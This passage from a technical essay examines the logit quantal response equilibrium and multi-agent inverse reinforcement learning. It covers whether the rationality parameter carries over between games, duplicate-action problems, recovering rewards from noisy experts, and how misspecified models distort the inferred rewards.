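Even a single λ can restrict predictions only weakly in some games. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting always earns 1 more, the predicted rate of cooperation is 1/(1 + exp(λ)), so some λ fits any rate below half. Games with more actions aren't always a stricter test. In a game McKelvey and Palfrey studied, each player has three actions, but one becomes so unattractive that λ only determines the split between the other two. Some λ fits almost any split in which the Nash action is at least as common as the alternative. Haile and colleagues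 therefore recommend working out which outcomes the model allows in each game before treating a good fit as a success.

### Does λ carry over to other games?

Researchers usually estimate λ afresh for each game, in which case the model makes no exact prediction about a game until they have seen people play it. A λ that carried over from one game to another would be far more useful, but McKelvey and Palfrey's own estimates don't suggest that it does. The table gives three that Turocy reproduces or cites, all with payoffs in 1982 US cents, so the units can't explain the differences.

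| Experiment | λ per cent of payoff | Largest minus smallest payoff, in cents | λ × that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, periods 1–16 | 1.85 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| O'Neill | 1.3 | 9.13 | 11.9 |
| Rapoport and Boebel | 0.25 | 11.41 | 2.9 |

At a λ of 1.85, the odds against a mistake that loses one cent are 6.4 to one, compared with only 1.3 to one at 0.25. If people judge payoffs relative to what is at stake, the rescaled λ in the last column should be roughly constant. It is similar for two of the experiments but four to six times as large for O'Neill's. So neither λ nor its rescaled version is roughly constant across all three games.

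The Boltzmann formula fits observed play less well when stakes change by larger amounts. Goeree and colleagues remark that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite experiments by Laury and Holt in which choices were no less variable when payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred. Under the formula, someone who picks the worse of two options 40 percent of the time should practically never pick it when payoffs are 100 times larger.

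Tests across games have given mixed results. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim a sum of money, both receive the lower claim, and the higher claimant pays a penalty to the other. The Nash equilibrium is the lowest possible claim whatever the penalty, but people claim much more when the penalty is small. Haile and colleagues note that QRE with one fixed distribution of errors explains how claims respond to the penalty. They also report that a formal test on auction data rejected a fixed distribution, and that Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across the games they analysed. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison on held-out games, QRE predicted worse than models that combined noise with limited reasoning.

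Across experiments, the formula therefore seems to predict the direction of changes in play better than it predicts exact frequencies. A researcher can reasonably expect a larger prize to attract more players, but shouldn't expect a λ estimated in one experiment to give accurate frequencies in another.

### Two estimates from the same choices

Even within one experiment, the estimate of λ can depend on whether researchers solve for the equilibrium or use Bajari and Hortaçsu's method, which relies on payoffs against observed play. The two methods gave completely different results for the last block of Ochs's data. For the first block, Turocy gets 1.85 by solving for the equilibrium and 1.01 with Bajari and Hortaçsu's method.

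We can see why by applying the second method to each player separately. Row's choices imply a λ of 0.47, while Column's imply 9.1. Row often passed over Up even though it was considerably better, whereas Column strongly favoured Right although it was only slightly better. No single λ fits both players well, and the two methods balance the two fits differently. In the third block, the separate values are 3.1 and 3.4, and both methods give a common λ of about 3.3. If players were in a logit QRE with a common λ, the two estimates would converge as the data grew. A large gap in a large sample is therefore evidence against the model.

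Column's 9.1 probably overstates how precise Column was. When the prize was large in Friedman and Ward's experiment, Column players expected Row to play Up much more often than Row did. If Ochs's Column players made the same mistake, they would have thought Right was far better than it was, and this false belief would have inflated the second method's estimate of λ.

In small samples, some of the difference between the estimates comes from the methods themselves. In Turocy's 100 simulations with a true λ of 1.5, the payoff method's estimates averaged 1.35 and the equilibrium method's averaged 1.50. The payoff method gave the lower estimate in 86 runs. This bias is small compared with the scatter of the individual estimates, and Turocy suggests it may not matter much to researchers mainly interested in something else, such as the players' risk aversion. These researchers often need the payoff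 method anyway, because solving for the equilibrium becomes impractical beyond roughly 100 strategies in total.

### Recent fits to people and language models

*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) compares people who chose move by move with people who stated their choices in advance. It finds that adding noisy responses to a model of limited reasoning significantly improved the fit in every class of games it examined. In the linear games, the resulting model also fitted significantly better than agent quantal response equilibrium, whichever way people made their choices. This agrees with the earlier evidence that people make costlier mistakes less often but don't correctly anticipate what others will do.

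Logit QRE also assumes that players' random choices are independent. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) drops this assumption. Its model takes the joint distribution with the greatest entropy among those that keep regret within limits set separately for each action of each player. The model fitted people's play in twelve games much better than logit QRE did. It also did better overall on 201,600 decisions that Zhao and colleagues collected from games between language models, using six versions of GPT-5. Logit QRE did better on human–AI data, as one would expect, because Zhao and colleagues had constructed those data by combining independent choices.

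The new model's flexibility weakens the comparison as evidence against logit QRE. In a game with two players and two actions each, the model has four regret limits to adjust, while the joint distribution of outcomes has only three free probabilities. Zhao and colleagues also fitted the limits to the same data they used to score the model. A test on new games would show whether the limits carry over any better than λ does.

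Unlike people, language models have a sampling temperature, which users can set to make the choice of each word more or less random. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, warn that a fitted λ mixes the effect of this setting with the model's response to payoffs. They had seven language models play several games, including one in which players make claims about a private number and can challenge each other's claims. When the number was low enough to make bluffing worthwhile in equilibrium, the models' bluffing rates ranged from 11 to 73 percent, compared with an equilibrium rate of 67 percent.

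Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that each model's own past rate of bluffing predicted its held-out choices at least as well as every QRE they tried. Rewording the prompt raised that rate from 8 percent to at least 65 percent for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but left Claude Haiku's near 59 percent. A λ fitted to GPT-4o-mini under one wording would therefore be of little use under the other. Their λ values are weak evidence about the formula because they computed them with payoffs from an earlier description of the game, which didn't match the game the models actually played. They also cite a 2025 study by Jia and colleagues, which fitted a variant of QRE to 22 language models in 13 one-shot games.

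Complexity is another reason to doubt that λ carries over from one game to another. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks games by how many steps of reasoning they need, how ambiguous their equilibria are and how far the players' interests conflict. People made the theoretically expected choice less often in more complex games (a correlation of −0.44). The correlation was nearly the same for ordinary language models (−0.40 to −0.42) but only −0.18 for GPT-OSS, a model that reasons before it answers. The Boltzmann formula accounts for complexity only through the payoffs, so if people choose worse in a harder game with the same payoff differences, the fitted λ must be lower.

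### Recorded driving

Outside the laboratory, *EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) modelled traffic as a Markov game and trained simulated drivers to approximate a logit QRE. It compared the simulated traffic with recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, mainly by measuring how improbable the recorded movements were under a smoothed distribution of the simulated ones. EvoQRE scored 2.83 bits per action, where lower is better, compared with 2.87 for a diffusion model that learns to generate traffic from data, 2.94 for a model of limited reasoning and 3.44 for a method that assumes perfectly rational drivers. It also came closest to the recorded distributions of speed and turning rate.

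The large gap between EvoQRE and the method with perfectly rational drivers suggests that allowing for noise helps. EvoQRE's lead over the diffusion model is no bigger than the variation between training runs. More importantly, the score measures the realism of the whole simulator, including a pre-trained traffic model, and can't show whether a driver's odds between two actions follow an exponential. None of the competing methods was a QRE with another form of noise. If the Q-values stayed fixed, Pham and colleagues' update rule for the drivers' policies would converge on the best action, not a Boltzmann policy, though they report that the trained policies ended up close to Boltzmann ones.

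The estimates of λ vary with the situation, averaging 7.2 with a standard deviation of 2.8 across scenarios. Highway merges gave about 9.1, and left turns across oncoming traffic about 5.4. Fitting λ to a second dataset, nuPlan, gave 6.8, so the average carried over quite well. But the recordings don't determine λ very precisely. Setting it to 2, 5, 10 and 15 gave scores of 2.96, 2.85, 2.81 and 2.88, a narrow range for such different levels of rationality.

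Pham and colleagues acknowledge that logit QRE can't directly represent correlated choices, such as drivers taking turns at a junction without signals. They expect the simulator to make up for some of this, because simulated drivers react to one another as the scene develops.

### Buses of different colours

Even with the right λ, the formula's predictions depend on how the researcher lists the actions. This follows from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which keeps the odds between two actions the same whatever else is available. Debreu's objection about duplicate buses applies here. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. If a blue bus that differs only in color starts running, the formula gives each option a third, so it predicts that a sixth of all commuters will switch from driving to taking a bus.

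In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A Boltzmann policy gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91 percent and the one distinct reply 9 percent.

IIA is nevertheless the basis of one of the strongest arguments for the formula. Pitis assumes that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, and that better actions are more likely. Let ψ(d) be the odds of choosing an action over one that is worth d less. With three actions, the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c, so

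$$\psi(d_1 + d_2) = \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)$$

If an advantage of 1 gives odds of k to one, an advantage of 2 must give k², and an advantage of one half must give √k. Because better actions are more likely, ψ always increases, so it can't rise and fall between these values. The only possibility is ψ(d) = k^d, which is the Boltzmann formula exp(λd) with λ = log k.

A second pair of assumptions concerns the value of having a set of actions to choose from. Improving an action must never lower this value, and an action's probability must depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. Pitis proves that these assumptions lead to the soft Bellman equation. Under that equation with λ = 1, giving an agent an exact duplicate of her only action adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the value of her position. Pitis interprets such a bonus as the value of being able to choose, but a choice between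 identical actions seems to be worth nothing.

The theorem requires at least three actions. With only two, no third action links the odds, and normally distributed errors satisfy the assumptions just as well as Gumbel errors. Many QRE experiments give each player only two actions, so the theorem provides no reason to prefer the exponential there. It also leaves k, and therefore λ, undetermined.

Pitis's theorem also assumes more about odds than ordinary IIA does. The power rule satisfies ordinary IIA, but its odds depend on the ratio of two payoffs instead of their difference. The theorem therefore excludes the power rule by assumption, although that rule fitted the longer centipede game better than the Boltzmann formula did. Pitis doesn't claim that people satisfy the assumptions, and offers them as principles for designing artificial agents. IIA still has to be tested for human behaviour,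 by checking whether the odds between two actions change when other actions are added or removed.

### A duplicate in matching pennies

In a game, listing one player's action twice also changes the prediction for the other player. Take matching pennies in which the matcher gets 1 if the coins match and the opponent gets 1 if they don't, with payoffs of 0 otherwise and λ = 1. Suppose that the matcher has two buttons for heads and one for tails, while the opponent has one of each. Let h be the total probability that the matcher plays heads and t the probability that the opponent does. Heads is worth t to the matcher and 1 − h to the opponent, so

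$$h = \frac{2e^{t}}{2e^{t} + e^{1-t}}, \qquad t = \frac{e^{1-h}}{e^{1-h} + e^{h}}$$

With one button for each action, both players would choose heads half the time. With the extra button, the matcher's probability of heads, h, rises to about 0.64 and the opponent's, t, falls to about 0.43. The button does nothing new, so the strategic situation hasn't changed, and the opponent's available actions are the same. But the opponent now expects heads more often and avoids it, which lowers the matcher's chance of winning from 50 to 48 percent.

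As λ rises, the effect fades faster for the matcher than for the opponent. At λ = 5, the matcher plays heads 52 percent of the time, which is nearly back to normal, but the opponent still plays it only 44 percent.

Whether real players would do this depends on why they make mistakes. Someone who presses buttons at random will press heads two times out of three. Someone who misjudges how often the opponent plays heads will misjudge the value of both heads buttons by the same amount, so the second button shouldn't matter. The Boltzmann formula gives every listed action its own independent error, which makes sense for slips of the finger but not for mistaken beliefs about the opponent.

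Regular QRE has the same problem, because its conditions imply that equally good actions are equally likely. When the matcher has two buttons for heads and one for tails, all three are equally good if both players choose heads half the time. The matcher would then have to press each button a third of the time, which means playing heads two-thirds of the time. An even split by both players is therefore not a regular QRE in this game, whatever the shape of the noise.

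### Grouping similar actions

Nested logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, deals with duplicates by putting similar actions into groups, or nests. The agent chooses a nest and then an action within it. If nest N has its own rationality parameter λ_N, and μ governs the choice between nests, the probabilities are

$$P(N) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{\mu}{\lambda_N} \log \sum_{a \in N} \exp(\lambda_N\, r(a))\Big), \qquad P(a \mid N) \propto \exp(\lambda_N\, r(a))$$

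A nest of n identical actions gets n^(μ/λ_N) times the weight of a single such action. If μ equals λ_N, this factor is n, as in the ordinary Boltzmann formula. If λ_N is much larger than μ, the factor is close to 1 and duplicates have little effect. With μ = 1 and λ_N = 10, the matcher with two heads buttons plays heads 51 percent of the time, and the opponent plays heads 49 percent of the time. The same values reduce the share of the ten paraphrases from 91 to 56 percent.

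The correction makes it harder to say what would count against the model. Haile and colleagues note that nested logit can violate monotonicity. Suppose an agent chooses among two identical actions worth 1, which share a nest, and a third action worth 0.9. With the same values of μ and λ_N, she takes each of the identical actions 27 percent of the time and the worse action 46 percent of the time. This is reasonable behaviour for someone who sees only two real options, but it violates monotonicity, the condition that Goeree and colleagues used to give QRE empirical content.

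Researchers also have to decide which actions are similar enough to share a nest. This is easy for two buttons with the same label, but much harder for routes through a city that share some of their roads. If researchers choose the nests after seeing the data, they regain some of the freedom to fit almost anything. They can avoid this by fixing the nests in advance, or by estimating them from one set of games and testing them on another.

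## Can rewards be recovered from imperfect experts?

An observer who trusts the Boltzmann formula can run it backwards. The logarithm of the odds between two actions equals λ times the difference in their expected rewards, so

$$r(a) - r(b) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

At λ = 1, the expert whose actions are worth 3, 2 and 0 chooses them about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent of the time. The log odds are 1 between the first two actions and 2 between the last two, which are the true differences in reward.

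We can infer from an expert's mistakes how much better one action is than another. If she were perfect, she would always take the better action, and we would learn only which one it is. Suppose that an observer knows the expert's rationality parameter λ and sees 1,000 choices between two actions whose rewards differ by 1. The inferred difference has a standard error of about 0.63 at λ = 0.1, where the choices are nearly random, and about 0.05 at λ = 2. At λ = 10 the expert errs about once in 22,000 choices, so the observer will probably see no mistakes and be unable to tell how much better the better action is.

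When other agents are present, the log odds give a difference in value between actions that depends on what those agents do. In the matching pennies game between Row and Column, Row plays Up 72 percent of the time at λ = 1. The log odds are 0.95, so the observer learns that Up was worth 0.95 more than Down when Column played Left 39 percent of the time. Row's prizes of 4 and 1 don't appear separately in the data. In a Markov game, the log odds give differences in Q-values, and the observer must also subtract the value of later play to recover the rewards.

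### Fitting several agents at once

Yu and colleagues developed multi-agent adversarial IRL (MA-AIRL) in 2019 for large Markov games whose transition probabilities the observer doesn't know. Earlier multi-agent methods relied on tables of states or on linear and quadratic programming, which become impractical in such games. MA-AIRL sets λ to 1 and assumes that the experts play a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE), in which agents take turns making Boltzmann responses to one another's current actions.

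To find the rewards that make the experts' behaviour most likely, an observer needs the probability of every observed combination of actions. LSBRE generally has no formula for this probability. Potential games are an exception, but the formula's denominator is a sum over all combinations of actions, and ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million combinations in every state.

Yu and colleagues therefore use the pseudolikelihood, which the statistician Julian Besag introduced in 1975. It replaces the joint probability with a product of each agent's probability of acting as it did, given what the others actually did:

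$$P(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid s) \approx \prod_i P_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}, s)$$

Each factor is an ordinary Boltzmann formula whose denominator sums over only one agent's actions. For the ten agents, this replaces the sum of ten million terms with ten sums of five terms each.

The game with two drivers shows why this can work. Suppose that each driver gets an unknown reward θ when they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, and that they match in 73 rounds out of 100. With λ = 1, the probability of a match under LSBRE is e^θ/(e^θ + 1), so the likelihood is highest at θ = log(73/27), or about 1. The pseudolikelihood includes the same probability twice for each round, once for each driver, and peaks at the same value. (It counts every round as two pieces of evidence, so anyone who treated it as an ordinary likelihood would be too confident in the estimate.)

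Yu and colleagues prove that as the number of demonstrations grows, maximising the pseudolikelihood gives the same rewards as maximising the joint likelihood. The theorem assumes that the demonstrations come from an LSBRE and is less convincing for competing agents, whose response rules may be incompatible.

### What the discriminator and the policy learn

In a long task, even one agent's factor requires a sum over every possible course of play. MA-AIRL avoids this sum by training two neural networks against each other for each agent. The policy network tries to act like the expert. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given action came from the expert and not from the policy. It must have the form

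$$D_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i) + q_i}$$

where q is the probability that the policy gives to the action and f is a function that the discriminator learns.

Suppose that in some state the expert takes an action 60 percent of the time and the policy takes it 30 percent of the time. If the discriminator is trained on equally many examples from both, it should output the probability that this action came from the expert, which is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or two thirds. Since q, the policy's probability, is fixed at 0.3, the output is correct only if exp(f) is 0.6, so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's probability. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise f − log q, which is equivalent to using f as the reward with an entropy bonus, and this moves the policy's probability from 30 percent towards 60. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator outputs one half, but f is still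 the logarithm of 0.6.

MA-GAIL, an earlier method that Yu and colleagues compared with their own, also trains a discriminator, but without this form. As the policy improves, the discriminator's output approaches one half for every action, so the reward cannot be recovered from it.

The function f is not yet the reward, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Imagine a change to a taxi driver's rewards that pays him 9 for entering an airport, then charges him 1 for every further step he spends there and 10 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, the charges are worth exactly 9 at the moment he enters, however long he stays. The change cancels out and his choices remain the same. Researchers call such changes potential shaping. MA-AIRL splits f into two parts to deal with them:

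$$f(s, a, s') = g(s, a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function h can absorb the shaping, which leaves g as the estimate of the reward. In the single-agent version of the method, g recovers the true reward up to a constant under suitable assumptions.

The training procedure that Yu and colleagues published is simpler than the theory behind it. Each policy depends only on the state, and each estimated reward depends only on the state and the agent's own action, so the learned agents can't respond to one another's current actions. Those responses distinguish LSBRE from quantal response equilibrium (QRE), so good results from this procedure are not evidence for one equilibrium concept over the other.

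### Programs that learn from programs

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL in simulated worlds where simple agents move around a plane. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker guides a listener to the right landmark. The learner saw 200 episodes of 50 steps each and never saw the rewards. The average returns (total rewards, where values closer to zero are better) were:

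| | Navigation | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | −43.2 | −12.71 |
| MA-AIRL | −47.5 | −12.73 |
| MA-GAIL | −52.8 | −12.81 |
| Random play | −391.3 | −125.8 |

MA-AIRL did better than the older method, MA-GAIL, in both tasks, but MA-GAIL had left little room for improvement. In navigation, MA-GAIL closed 97 percent of the gap between random play and the experts, and MA-AIRL closed 99 percent. In communication, both closed more than 99 percent.

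High returns also don't prove that a method has found the right rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong reward that produces good behaviour is acceptable for imitating an expert but not for understanding the expert's preferences. A competitive task called keep-away gave a more direct test. One agent tries to reach a target, while an adversary who doesn't know which landmark is the target tries to work it out and block the way. The linear correlation between inferred and true rewards, averaged over the two agents, was 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL, so the inferred rewards accounted for about half the variation in the true ones with MA-AIRL and a fifth with MA-GAIL. In navigation, the correlation for MA-GAIL began high and fell during training, as one would expect from a discriminator whose outputs all drift towards one half.

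In keep-away, the adversary trained by MA-AIRL seems to have played better than the expert it was meant to copy. The expert agent earned −6.80 against the expert adversary and −7.37 against the trained one, a difference larger than the variation between training runs.

All the experts in these tests were programs trained by reinforcement learning on the true rewards. Their errors came from imperfect training, not from false beliefs about opponents or limited steps of reasoning. The results therefore show that MA-AIRL can recover something close to the rewards of programs that pursue those rewards well, but not that its model of imperfection fits people.

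### Learning one agent's values at a time

Training two networks against each other is slow and often unstable. Haynam and colleagues avoid this with multi-agent marginal Q-learning (MAMQL). For each agent, MAMQL learns Q-values averaged over the other agents' likely actions and derives a Boltzmann policy from them. With the other agents' policies held fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, so IQ-Learn, an existing single-agent method, applies.

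IQ-Learn searches for Q-values instead of rewards. Under the soft Bellman equation, any set of Q-values implies a reward for each step, equal to the Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state. Training raises the implied rewards of the steps that experts took and lowers the value of the starting states. In the basic version, adding the same amount to every Q-value changes both quantities equally, so it doesn't improve the objective. Training can only improve it by raising the Q-values of the experts' actions relative to those of the alternatives.

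Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulated environments. In Gems, a grid world of their own design, each of two agents earns 1 for a gem of its own colour and six times as much for a purple gem, but they can collect purple gems only if both stand on one at the same moment. In Overcooked, two cooks earn 10 each for every soup they deliver. In the driving task, four cars cross a junction, and each earns 2 for arriving and loses 4 in a collision. The average returns were:

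| | Gems (each agent) | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Copying the experts' actions | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL almost matched the experts at the junction, but in Overcooked it earned only about half as much reward as they did. It needed 4,000 to 13,000 training episodes, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for the joint version of IQ-Learn and 100,000 for MA-AIRL. In Gems, the agents trained by joint IQ-Learn went only for purple gems, while those trained by MAMQL also picked up gems of their own colour on the way.

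MA-AIRL did worse here than simple copying in two of the three environments, although it came close to the experts in Yu and colleagues' own tests. How well these methods perform evidently depends a great deal on the task and on how carefully they are tuned.

Haynam and colleagues report that the rewards inferred by MAMQL had a mean squared error 3 to 300 times lower than those inferred by the competing methods. But squared error is a doubtful measure for rewards. Skalse and Abate note that two reward functions can be very different in substance when the squared error between them is small, and much the same when it is large. The driver's airport payments, for example, would count as a large error even though they don't change his behaviour.

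Averaging over the other agents also discards information, which is a more basic difficulty. In Overcooked, two cooks each have six actions, so every state has 36 combinations of actions, and a given cook's reward could be different for each one. The averaged Q-values put only six constraints on these 36 rewards. MAMQL fits a neural network that approximately satisfies the constraints, and whatever they leave undetermined depends on the network's inductive biases.

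The experts were again trained programs. Haynam and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and say that people may have biases that no Boltzmann policy of this kind can capture.

### Two equations for four payoffs

Better training can't supply information that the behaviour lacks. Consider a zero-sum game in which Row chooses Up or Down, Column chooses Left or Right, and Column pays Row an amount Q that depends on both choices. If Row plays Up with probability p and Column plays Left with probability q, the Boltzmann formula gives

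$$q\,(Q_{UL} - Q_{DL}) + (1-q)\,(Q_{UR} - Q_{DR}) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$p\,(Q_{UR} - Q_{UL}) + (1-p)\,(Q_{DR} - Q_{DL}) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Even if the observer knows λ and has measured p and q exactly, he has only two equations for four unknown payoffs. If both players choose each action half the time, the equations require only that Up-Left and Down-Right have the same payoff and that the other two outcomes have the same payoff. Row may gain a penny or a million pounds by matching Column's choice, or by avoiding a match, or all the payoffs may be zero. The observer can't distinguish these games by watching for longer.

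Without the zero-sum assumption, the problem is worse because each player has their own four payoffs, and there are still only two equations for all eight.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works out when the payoffs of a zero-sum game have a unique solution. If the players have m and n actions, their QRE gives m + n − 2 linear equations in the payoffs, one for each action beyond each player's first. Two players with ten actions each provide 18 equations for 100 payoffs, so the observer has to assume some structure. Liao and colleagues assume that every payoff is a weighted sum of d known features of the two actions. The weights are then unique exactly when d of the equations are linearly independent, which they call the rank condition.

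Suppose, for example, that Row gets x for Up-Left, y for Down-Right and nothing otherwise. This leaves two unknowns for two equations. If the true prizes are 4 and 1 and λ = 1, Row plays Up 48.9 percent of the time and Column plays Left 19.1 percent of the time. The equations become

$$0.191\,x - 0.809\,y = -0.045, \qquad 0.511\,y - 0.489\,x = -1.444$$

and their only solution is x = 4 and y = 1. If both players had chosen evenly, however, each equation would say only that x equals y. The rank condition would fail, and the size of the prizes would remain unknown.

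In practice the observer must estimate the players' probabilities from observed frequencies. In 250 rounds, Row could easily play Up 52 percent of the time by chance, and the inferred prizes would then be 3.4 and 0.7. Liao and colleagues prove that the error in the inferred payoffs shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Their bound implies that doubling the number of actions available to each player requires roughly four times as much data for the same accuracy. Rare actions are especially troublesome, because a small error in a tiny probability greatly changes its logarithm.

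When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues collect all the weights that nearly satisfy the equations and whose overall size stays below a set limit, rather than choosing one answer. With enough data, this collection contains every set of weights consistent with the players' true probabilities and shrinks towards exactly those. Reporting the whole collection seems more honest when an observer wants to know what the players value, since it shows what the data can't determine.

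They extend the method to Markov games, where it needs more assumptions. The observer first finds the Q-values at each step, then estimates the transition probabilities and subtracts the expected value of the next state. The reward at a step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one. The simplest version also requires the players to visit every state reasonably often. Liao and colleagues relax this requirement by assuming that the players' policies follow a formula with a limited number of parameters.

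### Estimating λ as well

Liao and colleagues assume λ is known, but it rarely is. *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, which builds on an earlier version of their paper, tries to estimate the rewards and λ together. λ and the rewards appear in the formula only as a product, so the equations in the example give only λx = 4 and λy = 1. The ratio of the prizes is therefore 4 to 1, but λ could have any value.

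To separate λ from the reward weights, the method assumes that the observer knows the size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the size is 1, so that x² + y² = 1, then λ is √17, or about 4.1, and the prizes are 0.97 and 0.24. If the observer assumes a size of 10 instead, λ is about 0.41 and the prizes are ten times larger. Given the right size, the solution is unique if the rank condition holds and the players don't choose uniformly. The estimates of λ and the weights then improve at the same rate as in Liao and colleagues' method.

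*Blind Inverse Game Theory* reports a test on random games with ten actions for each player, five features, weights of size 1 and a true λ of 0.5. Each estimate used 10,000 rounds of play, and the errors are averages over 50 trials:

| Method | Assumed λ | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| λ estimated, size of weights known | none | 0.12 |
| λ known | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| λ wrong | 1 | 0.50 |
| λ wrong | 0.25 | 1.04 |

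The large errors in the last two rows are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming twice the true λ halves the weights, which for weights of size 1 is already an error of 0.5, and assuming half the true λ doubles them, which is an error of 1. The new method avoids these errors because it is given the correct size of the weights in advance. The paper presents the new method's performance as near-ideal without prior knowledge of λ, but the method needs prior knowledge of the weights' size instead.

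Assuming a size for the rewards can still be worthwhile, since a wrong size affects only the scale of the estimates. In a further simulation, the relative weights of the features stayed accurate when the assumed size ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times that value. In an experiment, known sums of money can supply the scale. Outside the laboratory, an observer often knows neither the size of the rewards nor λ, and can recover only the ratios between the weights.

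The ratios depend on the assumption that both players have the same λ. If each has a separate value, the example has one more unknown and no additional equation. The simulated players in these tests also followed the QRE exactly, so the results don't show how well the method would work on people who depart from it.

### Changing what the expert faces

Another way to get more equations is to watch the same person in different situations. Suppose we know that λ = 1 and want to know how much better Up is than Down for Row against each of Column's actions. In the original matching pennies game, Column plays Left 20 percent of the time and Row plays Up half the time. This gives one equation in two unknowns. If Column switches to playing Left half the time and Row knows it, Row plays Up 82 percent of the time, which gives a second equation. Solving the two equations shows that Up is worth 4 more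 than Down against Left and 1 less against Right.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) turns this into a method for a learner that works with a human partner. The two share a reward that only the partner knows. In each episode the learner commits to a policy, and the partner sees it and responds either optimally or with a Boltzmann policy. In the paper's example, a person walks through a maze towards a target while the learner decides which doors to unlock. A route through one arrangement of doors is consistent with many targets, so the learner tries other arrangements to find out the person's target.

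Kleine Büning and colleagues show that the learner can infer the reward efficiently if its policies have a large enough effect on what the partner faces. In experiments on random problems and specially built mazes, a learner that chose its policies this way estimated the reward much better than standard IRL. The approach requires the partner to see the learner's policy before responding. If the partner had to guess which doors were open, the learner could mistake a wrong guess for a preference.

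### When the model of the expert is wrong

Skalse and Abate ask what happens to the inferred reward when experts don't follow the assumed formula. They consider three models of behaviour: perfect optimality, a Boltzmann policy over optimal Q-values, and maximum causal entropy. For each model, they prove necessary and sufficient conditions for a departure from it to be harmless. To judge harm, they measure the distance between two rewards by how much someone could lose by optimising one when the other is correct.

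All three models tolerate some kinds of error, but slight errors in the discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a reward of 1 now or an unknown reward in 20 steps. If her discount factor is 0.9, the later reward must be worth 8.2 to her. An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.95 will infer that it is worth only 2.8. If she could have either that reward or one worth 5 immediately, she would prefer the one worth 8.2, but an assistant that relied on the observer's inference would give her the one worth 5.

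The error can even be unlimited. If the taxi driver is paid 9.5 to enter the airport, then charged 0.5 for each further step there and 10 for leaving, the payments seem to cancel out to an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95. But if the driver's true discount factor is 0.9, entering and leaving at the next step is worth a net 0.5. Multiplying all the payments by 1,000 raises this incentive to 500, yet they still seem to cancel out to the observer, who could not rule them out whatever the driver did. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that human discounting doesn't follow any constant factor, so this is a serious concern for inference about people.

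Their results also limit how a reward inferred with the correct model can be used. The remaining ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the expert acted, but this isn't guaranteed in a new one. If someone always takes the same road to a shop, we can't tell whether she likes the road or the shop, so we can't predict whether she would take a second road if one opened.

Skalse and Abate prove these results for a single agent in a Markov decision process, not for the joint inference of several agents' rewards. But if we hold the other agents' policies fixed, their behaviour becomes part of the transition probabilities that the remaining agent faces. An observer who is slightly wrong about those policies, or about what the agent expects of them, then has slightly wrong transition probabilities, which is one of the errors that can ruin the inference. Inferring all the agents' rewards at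 once is unlikely to remove this problem.

Ochs's matching pennies experiment allows a small check with human players, because we know the true payoffs. Suppose an observer knows every payoff except Row's prize for Up-Left and assumes that both players are in a logit QRE with the same λ. Column's choices then determine λ, and Row's choices determine the prize. Applied to the observed frequencies, with payoffs in 1982 US cents as before, this gives:

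| Periods | Inferred λ | Inferred prize | True prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 9.1 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| 17–32 | 2.7 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| 33–48 | 3.4 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| 49–52 | negative | none | 1.11 |

The inference is almost right in the third block but off by half in the first. Chance may explain part of the error, because Row's play in the first block was so close to even that a small change would greatly alter λ. Column players' mistaken beliefs about Row, which would make them look more precise than they were, could explain the rest. The observer assigns the resulting high λ to both players, and so takes Row's nearly even choices as a sign that Row hardly cares between Up and Down, which implies a small prize.

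Observers can reduce such errors by using a more accurate model of behaviour. Skalse and Abate report that *Human irrationality* found large errors in inferred rewards under the wrong model and smaller ones as the model improved. They also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that learning the model from the same choices as the rewards always admits degenerate solutions. The negative λ in the last block of Ochs's data suggests how this can go wrong. If λ can be negative, a person who seeks a reward and a person who tries to avoid it can behave identically, because reversing the signs of λ and every reward leaves the formula unchanged.

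## Do games justify the model better than solitary choice does?

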